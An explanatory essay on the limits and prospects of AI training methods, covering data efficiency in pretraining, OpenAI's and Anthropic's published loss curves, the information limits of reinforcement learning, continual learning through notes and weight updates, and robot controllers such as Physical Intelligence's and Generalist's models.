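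Some design improvements also become more valuable with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of a model's weights for each token. In its made-up example, the design might save 10% at 10²⁰ operations but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, it doesn't mean that models became better learners, because the same model learns faster from well-chosen text than from random web pages. The 3.7-fold gain from better recipes, about 24% a year, is closer to what Gu and Byrnes have in mind. If all of it counted as data efficiency, closing the 50,000-fold gap between a model and a person would take about 50 years at that rate.

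Better text might still keep pretraining going for a long time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel that automated researchers could do much of the work of improving text by trial and error, training models on different text and measuring results.

### Learning from 200 million tokens

Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford worked directly on data efficiency in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), fixing the amount of text and allowing unlimited compute. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate of the language a person takes in by adulthood.

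Training a bigger model for more passes over the same text helped at first, but then the models began to memorise the text and did worse on text they hadn't seen. Kim's team reduced the problem with weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight toward zero during training, so that a weight stays large only if it keeps helping the model fit the data. The best setting was 30 times stronger than usual. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Each model makes somewhat different mistakes, so some of the mistakes cancel.

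The team projected that, with unlimited compute, the combined method would need 5.17 times less data than their baseline to reach the same loss. They used their scaling laws to predict a similar saving on larger datasets. Running a group of models would take a lot of compute, but the team distilled one group into a single model an eighth of its size and kept 83% of the benefit.

In 2026 a small company called Q Labs went further with an open competition, NanoGPT Slowrun. The company reported that ten models of 1.8 billion weights each, trained on 100 million tokens, together matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. Both projects use more compute so that they need less data. Labs can increase their compute faster than people write new web pages, so this approach should become more attractive.

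The BabyLM Challenge, an academic competition, limits its main track to 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the early teens. The winning entries in the first round, in 2023, beat models trained on trillions of words. But the tests mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding, and the winners couldn't do anything like the work of a frontier model. The 2024 winner combined two ways of predicting missing words. Entries that used more training compute generally did better. No entry in the track for images and text beat the organisers' baselines, which is weak evidence against the idea that seeing the world makes language easier to learn.

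Investors are also funding the search for much more data-efficient training methods. Flapping Airplanes, a lab founded by Aidan Smith and the brothers Ben and Asher Spector, launched in January 2026 with $180 million for this work. Its backers include Google's venture arm and Sequoia, which also invested in Silver's company.

A five- to tenfold saving would greatly help a lab that is running out of text. If it held at frontier scale, 300 trillion tokens would train a model as well as 1,500 to 3,000 trillion do now. The saving is still small compared with the human advantage. A model that needs 50,000 times as much data as a person would need 5,000 times as much even after a tenfold saving. The methods are mostly careful versions of old techniques, which suggests that developers neglected data efficiency while text was plentiful and that more easy gains may remain.

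### Two labs publish their losses

OpenAI's loss record attracted so much attention because frontier labs rarely reveal anything comparable about their training. OpenAI tested its models after pretraining and before any RL, and overfeed.news reports that letting a model reason in writing doesn't lower its loss, so the figures reflect only pretraining.

A loss is easier to understand as a probability. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as 0.99, which means the model typically assigned the correct next token a probability of about 37% (e^(−0.99) ≈ 0.37). GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40%, and the loss of 0.76 at which OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics began corresponds to 47%. At 0.69, in the middle of the range that Pachocki is watching for, the probability would typically be about 50%.

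In Cotra and Denain's fit, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the new pace, compared with more than three years at the old one.

The earlier decline was very uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as the fitted line falls in three and a half years. It then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from RL and other training after the first stage. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

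Scaling laws would normally predict a slowdown. In the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in tokens removes 48% of the loss that comes from having too little data, and another tenfold increase removes only 25% of the original amount. To keep its loss falling at a steady rate, a lab has to increase its data or model size faster and faster, unless its methods improve.

Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that the company's loss also fell over time, from Claude 1 to recent internal models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two labs' curves are comparable, because each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The curves show that pretraining was still improving at both labs in 2026, but not which lab pretrains better.

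### Why did OpenAI's loss fall faster?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but lists reasons for caution. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. It also may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens.

A tokeniser change can raise a model's measured loss without making the model worse. If the new tokeniser cuts the same file into 5% fewer tokens, each token covers more text and is harder to predict, so a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change hid some real progress during the flat years and made the later acceleration look sharper than it was. But the change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

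Ord's other objection is that OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models train on more code than their predecessors. A lab that doubled the share of code in its training text would get a lower loss on code without making its models better at learning. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) accepts the curve as good evidence of progress but agrees that some of the gains may come from working out how much code to include.

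Ivanov has some evidence that this doesn't matter much. He measured the losses of 19 open models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text rose and fell together, and he found the same relationship between loss and capability whichever kind he used. He didn't test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could settle the question for them by publishing the same chart for ordinary prose.

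The explanation that best fits the public record is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In December 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI was working on a model code-named Garlic, with fixes for problems the company had run into in pretraining. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, very close to the break in METR's fit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

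OpenAI had also been adding computing power during those two years without using it for much larger pretraining runs. Once the problems were fixed, it could scale up several times in quick succession. The gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra was probably five or six months, and outsiders think a lab's largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up between them. gw doesn't claim the theory is definitely right, but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation.

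GPT-4.5 supports this account. It had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, so OpenAI could already reach that loss in early 2025 by building a bigger model. But it apparently couldn't make such models cheap enough to run or keep scaling them up. New servers with more memory, which can run larger models at a reasonable cost, may have removed part of that obstacle in 2026.

Better data and algorithms must have contributed something, since two years of research presumably improved both, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come in 2027 at the earliest, which suggests he doesn't think the 2026 decline came from such a burst.

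If the theory is right, OpenAI's loss should soon start falling more slowly, because a lab can catch up only once. If the loss is still falling by 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, there will have to be another explanation.

Capability indexes show no such break. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)). It could also arise if Ord is right about the measurements, or if gains from RL slowed while pretraining sped up.

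### The figures that would show better data efficiency

Suppose a lab trains one model on 10 trillion tokens and gets a loss of 0.91, then trains another of the same size on 100 trillion and gets 0.76. Whether the second model learned more from each token depends on something the two losses don't reveal, which is how the old method would have done with more text:

gain in data efficiency = tokens the old method would need to reach the new loss ÷ tokens the new method used

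If the old method would also have reached 0.76 with 100 trillion tokens, the gain is 1, and the lab has only used more data. If the old method would have needed 300 trillion, the new one is three times as data-efficient. To estimate this without a giant training run, a lab can train several small models with the old method and extrapolate their scaling law.

Davidson describes the same calculation for compute, again with made-up numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. But some of that gain may come from methods that only help in larger runs. To remove this effect, the company can train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that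 model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at a constant scale.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. This would show how much of the decline the company bought with more computation. It still wouldn't show data efficiency, because compute depends on weights multiplied by tokens. A lab that doubles the size of its model and halves its text uses the same compute with much less data. The most useful figures would be these:

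| Figure for each model | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Training tokens, with repeated and synthetic text listed separately | Whether the lab needed more human text to lower its loss |
| Number of weights, in total and used per token | How much of the decline came from larger models |
| Training compute | How much came from spending more |
| Old method's projected loss at the new scale | How much the method itself improved |
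| Loss on prose as well as code | Whether the training mix distorts the trend |

The labs have commercial reasons to keep most of this private. Pachocki wrote that even the loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. METR reported that when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company said it was redacting details that "could accelerate other AI developers". The Allen Institute publishes its tokens, weights and training methods, so outsiders can do these calculations for Olmo 3. But that model used about 1/400 of the pretraining compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and a method that saves data at one scale may not save as much at another.

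## Can models keep learning from their own work?

Silver and Sutton call for AI to learn from experience, which language models have so far done through reinforcement learning. This method has worked very well in mathematics and programming, where a program can score the model's attempts. But developers have to prepare the tasks in advance, and the learning stops when they release the model.

### At most one bit per attempt

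A pass-or-fail reward carries little information. If a model passes a task with probability p, the average information in each result, measured in bits, is:

information = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This peaks at 1 bit when the model passes half the time. A model that passes a quarter of the time, as in the earlier dates function example, gets 0.81 bits per attempt. A model that passes 1% of the time gets 0.08 bits.

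On long tasks, the model has to write a lot before it gets that bit of information. Toby Ord estimates how much in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). His figures for tokens per attempt are rough guesses, because labs rarely publish the actual numbers.

| Kind of training | Tokens per result | Bits per token, at most |
|---|---|---|
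| Late pretraining | 1 | about 3 |
| RL on hard reasoning problems | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| RL on software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours | 1 million | 0.000001 |

A model can therefore get about 3,000 bits from a 1,000-token page in pretraining. To get as much from million-token tasks, it would need at least 3,000 attempts, or three billion tokens. Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token may be too high, since GPT-4's loss of 0.91 on OpenAI's code works out at 1.3 bits per token, but using the lower figure barely changes the comparison.

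These are upper limits, and some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in pretraining data is useless, such as the exact wording of a careless forum comment, whereas whether a program works always matters. Developers can also give partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could learn more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

It may be better to train models on more of what happens during an attempt. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), an essay responding to Silver and Sutton, points out that a failed test shows only that something is wrong, while an error message may show where, and a colleague could explain why. Most of this information is lost when a model is trained on a single reward number. SDPO, the method that Epoch AI hid from its AI researchers, is meant to recover some of it by training on the feedback itself.

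### What reinforcement learning has added

Despite this inefficiency, RL has produced large gains, such as the one from GPT-4o to o3. Faisal also gives Kaplan's figures for o1 and GPT-4.5, with all four scores taken from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
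| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5 with, by Ord's account, roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4, but it scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

RL isn't the only cause of the gains, because reasoning models also write much more before they answer. OpenAI said it had increased both RL training compute and the amount of reasoning tenfold in developing o3. That brought a gain of 6.5 points over o1, less than half the 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1.

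The speed-up may also happen only once per lab. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. METR tentatively credits most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects it is the same RL speed-up that OpenAI had earlier. The data for individual labs are too sparse to settle this.

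The most striking results have come in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, that is about 100 years of work by a single agent. In November, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. A year earlier, Byrnes had cited the prize for proving it as an example of money failing to produce an answer.

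People may have supplied some of the ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Agents can also solve a problem without learning from it. If they find a proof, the model's weights don't change unless the lab trains the model on that proof.

### Developers buy experience one skill at a time

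Most office work has no equivalent of the proof checker in mathematics. To train a model with RL to do bookkeeping, a developer needs a practice environment, which might include a working copy of some accounting software, a folder of invoices, and a program that checks whether the final ledger is right. Someone has to build this environment, and experts have to write examples to go with it. According to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the companies that supply these examples and environments earn billions of dollars a year, and he expects that to reach tens of billions soon.

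This is far from an agent that learns from whatever it encounters. Ord worries that skills learned this way won't transfer to other tasks. DeepMind's early game-playing programs were superhuman at the games they trained on, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder for a program to learn another, and the Go program couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, so a higher score on one test usually meant that the model had improved elsewhere too. Ord expects higher scores to become a weaker sign of broad improvement as labs rely more on RL.

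Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some support. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models on those three. But all three consist largely of programming and mathematics, which labs had deliberately targeted.

The exception was WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. Progress there followed a single straight line. WeirdML is also a programming test with automatic scoring, so a lack of verifiable rewards can't be the reason. Epoch AI suggests the reason may be that models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent RL training hasn't focused on. If so, some of the gains on other tests depend on being able to try things repeatedly. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML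 results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

The Remote Labor Index is better evidence about ordinary work. It gives agents real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural drawings, and measures how often people judge the result to be at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

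No program can reliably check whether an animation is good, so the rise shows that the present paradigm isn't limited to tasks with verifiable rewards. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that RL improves only a few narrow skills. Perhaps skills from coding carried over, such as planning a long job and checking the files before sending them, or perhaps labs also bought examples and environments for this kind of work. Better pretraining probably helped too. The index can't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference doesn't matter to a client who gets a good animation.

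But each project comes with a full brief, so the index doesn't test whether an agent would do better on its fiftieth job for a client than on its first.

### Notes and weights

An agent can improve on the job before the next model is released, either by keeping notes or by having its weights updated.

Without either, a model loses what it learned during a conversation when the conversation ends, because that learning was only in its context window, the text it can read at one time. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people can't form new memories.

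Agents already use notes to get around this. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how the method could work at its best. After each task, the agent writes a few short memories, such as "this company prefers German", and longer documentation that it can look up later. The memories stay in the context window permanently. With a window of a million tokens, half of it reserved for the current task, and ten tasks a day that each add 1,000 tokens of memories, the space lasts:

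(1,000,000 − 500,000) ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

An agent that wrote only 1,000 tokens of notes a day would have room for 500 days. By then the lab may have released a new model, which can read the old notes and shorten them.

Writing useful notes is difficult. The agent has to judge what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't know, and the copy has to recognise when a note doesn't apply. The essay reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up irrelevant notes while Claude ignored them. RL could train this skill by rewarding an agent for how well later copies perform with its notes, on both similar and unrelated tasks, minus a penalty for length. The author hasn't tested this idea.

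Notes work well for facts but less well for skills. A person can write down where the invoices are, but not everything they have learned about which invoices look suspicious. For a model to store that kind of knowledge, its weights probably have to change.

### Why new training damages old skills

Changing the weights after release is risky because many skills share the same weights. Suppose an old skill works only when two weights add up to 10, and both are 5. A new task needs the first weight to be 8. Training on the new task alone raises it to 8, so the sum becomes 13 and the old skill stops working, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the developer mixes in some examples of the old skill, training also lowers the second weight to 2, and both skills work.

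Mixing in old examples is called replay. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, combined replay with a method that favours updates useful for both old and new data. Both methods reduced forgetting. Using a little replay was a better use of compute than enlarging the model, but using a lot was not. Replay suits labs that have the original training data, which customers who download a model usually don't.

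Three other approaches try to make the updates themselves better:

- **Writing its own lessons.** In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage and write study notes about it, then trained the model on the notes. RL rewarded notes that led to better answers once the passage was gone. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers, and training on the notes gave 47.0%. But as the model studied more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones.
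- **Changing fewer weights.** Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a model a large bank of memory slots, also in 2025, and updated only the slots that a new fact used much more than ordinary text did. After the model learned a set of new facts by ordinary training, its score on general questions fell by 89%. With the selective updates it learned the new facts as well, and the score fell by only 11%.
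- **Predicting the update.** In February 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and directly produces a small patch for the model's weights. The patched model could find a hidden detail in documents over four times as long as its context window, with nearly perfect accuracy.

All three results come from small models, and they mostly tested whether a model could recall facts. A useful employee also has to learn how to do things, over months, without getting worse at anything important. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has nevertheless said that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

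### A product that trains on live use

At least one widely used product already learns from its users. Cursor, a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. In September 2025 the company described how it trains Tab by RL on more than 400 million requests a day. In its example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while staying silent earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

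0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor releases an updated version, collects users' reactions for 1.5 to 2 hours, and trains again. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

Tab learns from experience with real people rather than from prepared tasks, and it does so several times a day. This works because each attempt is short, feedback arrives within seconds, and millions of people provide it. An agent that spends a week on a market report has none of these advantages. Tab also learns what programmers in general want rather than how one company works.

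Live updates also create a safety problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that after six months of live updates, users have a different model from the one the developer tested. A lab can repeat its tests before each monthly release much more easily than after every conversation.

### Can an imitator learn how to learn?

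Byrnes, who expects a simpler, brain-like algorithm to replace language models, doesn't think notes or longer context windows will ever amount to real continual learning. In a 2026 essay, he imagined a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, adjusting its weights over a million rounds. A second network, built like a language model, trains to imitate the program's play at every stage, and then its weights are frozen. To go on imitating the program as it improves, the second network would have to reproduce the effect of the program's weight changes using only the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, and that the network could copy the skill it was trained on but not keep improving.

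Byrnes makes the same point about language models with another thought experiment. He imagines removing everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books, because the subject's concepts build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can build only a limited number of unfamiliar concepts on one another before it has to produce the next token.

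Readers objected that a model can write down what it has worked out and read it back, which removes the fixed limit. It might write itself a paragraph explaining matrices and use it to tackle eigenvectors, and RL could train it to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model would have to understand its own notes with the same unchanged weights, while a student's brain changes over weeks of study until the notes become easy to read.

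Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Some researchers have trained small networks on records of other programs learning, and report that the networks learned how to learn. Byrnes suspects that the networks just copied good strategies from late in the records. A fairer test would be to cut the records off while the original program was still playing badly, then check whether the network went on to play better than any play in the records it had seen.

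Byrnes's argument is convincing for a model with frozen weights that learned only by imitation, but today's models also go through RL. He also doubts that language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights without outside help. The mathematical results of 2026 make that doubt harder to justify, although a proof can be new without introducing a new concept, and a proof checker is a kind of outside help that most subjects lack.

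### Would frequent retraining be enough?

*When Memories Get Good* argues that none of this matters much in practice. Agents can rely on notes between releases, and each new model is more intelligent than the last. If the gap between releases shrank from 50 days to a day or an hour, the result would be "functionally identical" to continual learning. People may learn in a similar way, since the brain seems to hold recent memories in the hippocampus and slowly transfer them to long-term storage.

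*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that a lab wouldn't be doing continual learning if it collected successful sessions from its coding agent and added them to the training data for a new release every month. The essay accepts that this might still produce very powerful coding agents.

Frequent retraining should work well for knowledge that many customers need, such as how to use a new programming language, because the lab can gather thousands of examples. It works badly for knowledge that only one company has, because that company may refuse to let a lab train on its private records, and the lab wouldn't want to put one customer's secrets into a model that everyone uses. A separate copy for each customer would solve the privacy problem, but the lab would have to update every copy whenever it released a new model, and running many different copies costs more than running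 one.

A separate copy would also have little to learn from, because a month of one employee's work is a tiny amount of data for today's training methods. Faster releases don't help with the parts of a job that nobody can write down unless the model also learns more from each example.

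## Does robot learning need a new method?

Physical skills are especially hard to write down, which is partly why LeCun and Li expect robots to need a different kind of AI. But most companies that build general-purpose robot controllers are betting on the method used for language models, which is to pretrain on a large body of human behaviour, fine-tune, and then add RL. It has worked better than many people expected, though mainly on short or repetitive tasks.

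### How a robot makes an espresso

The standard controller is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one, built by the start-up Physical Intelligence, that can use a professional espresso machine. The controller starts from Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, already trained on text and images. It can therefore recognise a coffee cup and interpret "make me an espresso" before it trains on any robot data.

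The next step uses demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and every movement. Physical Intelligence combined tens of thousands of hours of these recordings, from many kinds of robot, with images and text from the web.

When someone asks for an espresso, the model receives that instruction, images from three cameras and the current position of the arms. It generates a subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup". The action expert, an output stage with another 860 million weights, then produces joint angles and gripper commands, 50 per second.

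The action expert can't just learn the average of what people did. If half of them reached around the left side of the coffee grinder and half around the right, the average movement would hit the grinder. Physical Intelligence avoids this with a method called flow matching, which mixes each demonstrated movement with random noise:

blend = η · demonstrated movement + (1 − η) · noise

Here η is a random number between 0 and 1. The network takes the blend as input and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the movement. To generate a movement, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference a little at a time. Some starting noise leads to the left-hand path and some to the right-hand path, but very little leads to the grinder.

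### Half a million hours of people's hands

Do robot controllers keep improving with more data, as language models do? The best public evidence comes from the start-up Generalist AI. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. Generalist pretrained versions on different amounts of this data, fine-tuned them on the same tasks, and measured how badly each predicted the next movement. The error followed a power law:

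error = (C / D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, and C and α are constants fitted for each task. The amount of data needed depends heavily on α. With a hypothetical α of 0.2, doubling the data would cut the error by 13%, and halving the error would take 32 times as much data. At the 10,000 hours a week Generalist was collecting, that would take about 16 years, though its collection was already speeding up.

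Model size also mattered. A model with 1 billion weights soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. This could explain why earlier researchers, who had smaller models and much less data, didn't see the pattern.

A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will finish its task, because small mistakes add up. So Generalist also tested the models on real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching, and found that more pretraining raised success rates.

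In April 2026 Generalist presented GEN-1, trained on over half a million hours. It needed only about an hour of robot data to learn each of these tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist ran these tests itself on tasks it selected, and it says other tasks it tried fell short of 99%. The jump from GEN-0 to GEN-1 also doesn't isolate the effect of data, because Generalist changed the algorithms, used more compute and added RL. But the no-pretraining column is hard to explain unless pretraining on physical data helps a great deal.

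GEN-0 and GEN-1 were pretrained without robots, on data from people who wore cheap recording devices while they worked. GEN-1 was first trained on a robot during the final hour of task training. Data collected this way is much cheaper than demonstrations by remote control, which require a robot as well as a person. Ordinary video of people at work would be cheaper still, but it doesn't record forces or exact hand movements, so a developer has to estimate the movements from the images. Other companies are collecting data on a similar scale. Xiaomi has trained a VLA on over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, according to a paper cited in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026).

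In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that the company's newest model can copy a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any change to its weights. The demonstration goes into the model's context window, which holds 30 seconds of video and other sensor data. Across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the model succeeded 59% of the time. Ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations raised that to 83% and changed the weights by less than 0.15%.

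Generalist hadn't trained the model to learn this way. Language models gained a similar ability with GPT-3 in 2020, also as a by-product of pretraining, so this is good evidence that the training method for language models carries over to robots. The model could also combine two separate demonstrations, unzipping a pouch and then taking money out of it, by adding movements in between that neither demonstration contained. But the tasks were all simple and short, and Generalist describes the skills learned from a single demonstration as brittle.

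### Two-fingered grippers and five-fingered hands

Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) describes a reasoning model that monitors the room, plans the steps and checks progress, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) that carries out the steps. The system can control a humanoid robot's whole body, so the robot can walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. A smaller version that runs on the robot can adapt to a new two-armed body with a few hours of data, usually fewer than 200 examples.

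DeepMind's published success rates show how uneven these abilities were. According to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a robot with a two-fingered gripper succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time. A robot with a five-fingered hand managed only 40% on sealing a ziplock bag and 36% on a task that involved screwing something in. Unscrewing went better, presumably because the hand doesn't have to keep the parts aligned while it turns them.

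On 10 November DeepMind released its latest robot model, which Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as more dexterous, reliable and safe. On the product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind claims "human-level dexterity" with five-fingered hands. That would be a huge improvement in under four months, but the page lists no success rates, so the July figures are a safer guide to what such hands can do.

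### Learning by practice

A robot that only imitates people has trouble becoming faster or more reliable than they are. It also runs into situations that the demonstrators never did, such as two flattened boxes stuck together. Physical Intelligence addresses these problems with a method called RECAP, which lets the espresso robot learn from its own attempts.

The robot tries the task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong. The reward is −1 for each step, then 0 for success or a large negative number for failure. A second network serves as the value function V, whose correct value on a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left.

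RECAP then compares the predictions before and after each short stretch of movement:

advantage = reward during the stretch + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose V predicts that 1,000 steps remain. If the robot works for 50 steps and V then predicts 900, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, because the robot has got further than expected. If it fumbles the coffee handle during those 50 steps and V then predicts 1,400, the advantage is −450.

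Movements above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The VLA trains on all the movements with their labels, and when deployed it always receives the positive label. Failures are useful too, because the model learns what separates them from good movements. Physical Intelligence labels every human correction as positive, assuming the expert knew what to do.

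Practice more than doubled how many espressos the robot successfully made per hour and how many items of mixed laundry it successfully folded. It also roughly halved the failure rate on both tasks. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except mixed laundry. In a stricter test, a T-shirt counted as folded only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

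That is a small number of attempts for RL. It was enough because the robot already did the tasks fairly well after imitation.

Amin and colleagues' method still relies on people to judge results, make corrections and reset the scene after each attempt. The robot also explored very little, so it refined a skill it already had and wouldn't have discovered a completely different one. It learned in batches, with a full round of training after each round of practice.

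Practising each task separately would be a slow way to make a general-purpose robot. In 2026 Physical Intelligence followed up with a single general model, trained on demonstrations, robots' own attempts and first-person video of people. Labels for the quality and speed of each recording let the model learn from poor ones without copying them. The company says the model matched the specialist models' dexterity without separate training for each task. Generalist also used RL in GEN-1, which can work faster than the people it learned from. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models.

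### Controllers that predict video

The main alternative to the VLA starts from a model that generates video. Yilun Du and colleagues demonstrated this approach in 2023 with a system that took a picture of the scene and an instruction, then generated a video of a robot carrying out the instruction. A second network worked out the movement that would lead from each frame to the next, and the robot made those movements.

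Video models are attractive because video contains information about motion that captions and still images lack. If a model learns from ordinary footage of towel folding how cloth falls, the scarce robot data is needed only to teach it how the robot's own joints produce the motion.

Newer versions, called world action models, predict the video and the movements together. Nvidia's DreamZero, from early 2026, has 14 billion weights. In Nvidia's tests on real robots, it did more than twice as well as leading VLAs on new tasks and in new places. But generating video takes a lot of computation, so Nvidia's engineers had to work hard to get DreamZero to choose movements seven times a second.

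A robot may not need to generate video while it works. *Fast-WAM*, a 2026 paper, trained a controller to predict video but skipped the prediction at run time. The controller performed about as well as versions that generated video first, and it ran much faster. Leaving video prediction out of training hurt performance far more than skipping it at run time. This suggests that video prediction is useful mainly for training. If so, VLA developers could add it to their own training. Physical Intelligence's 2026 model already combines the two designs by using a world model to generate images of the next subgoal for the VLA.

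LeCun would object to generating pixels at all. His former team's V-JEPA 2, a third design, predicts abstract descriptions instead. All three designs pretrain on recordings that people made, so they add to the present paradigm instead of replacing it.

### "Pretraining gives priors. Experience gives growth."

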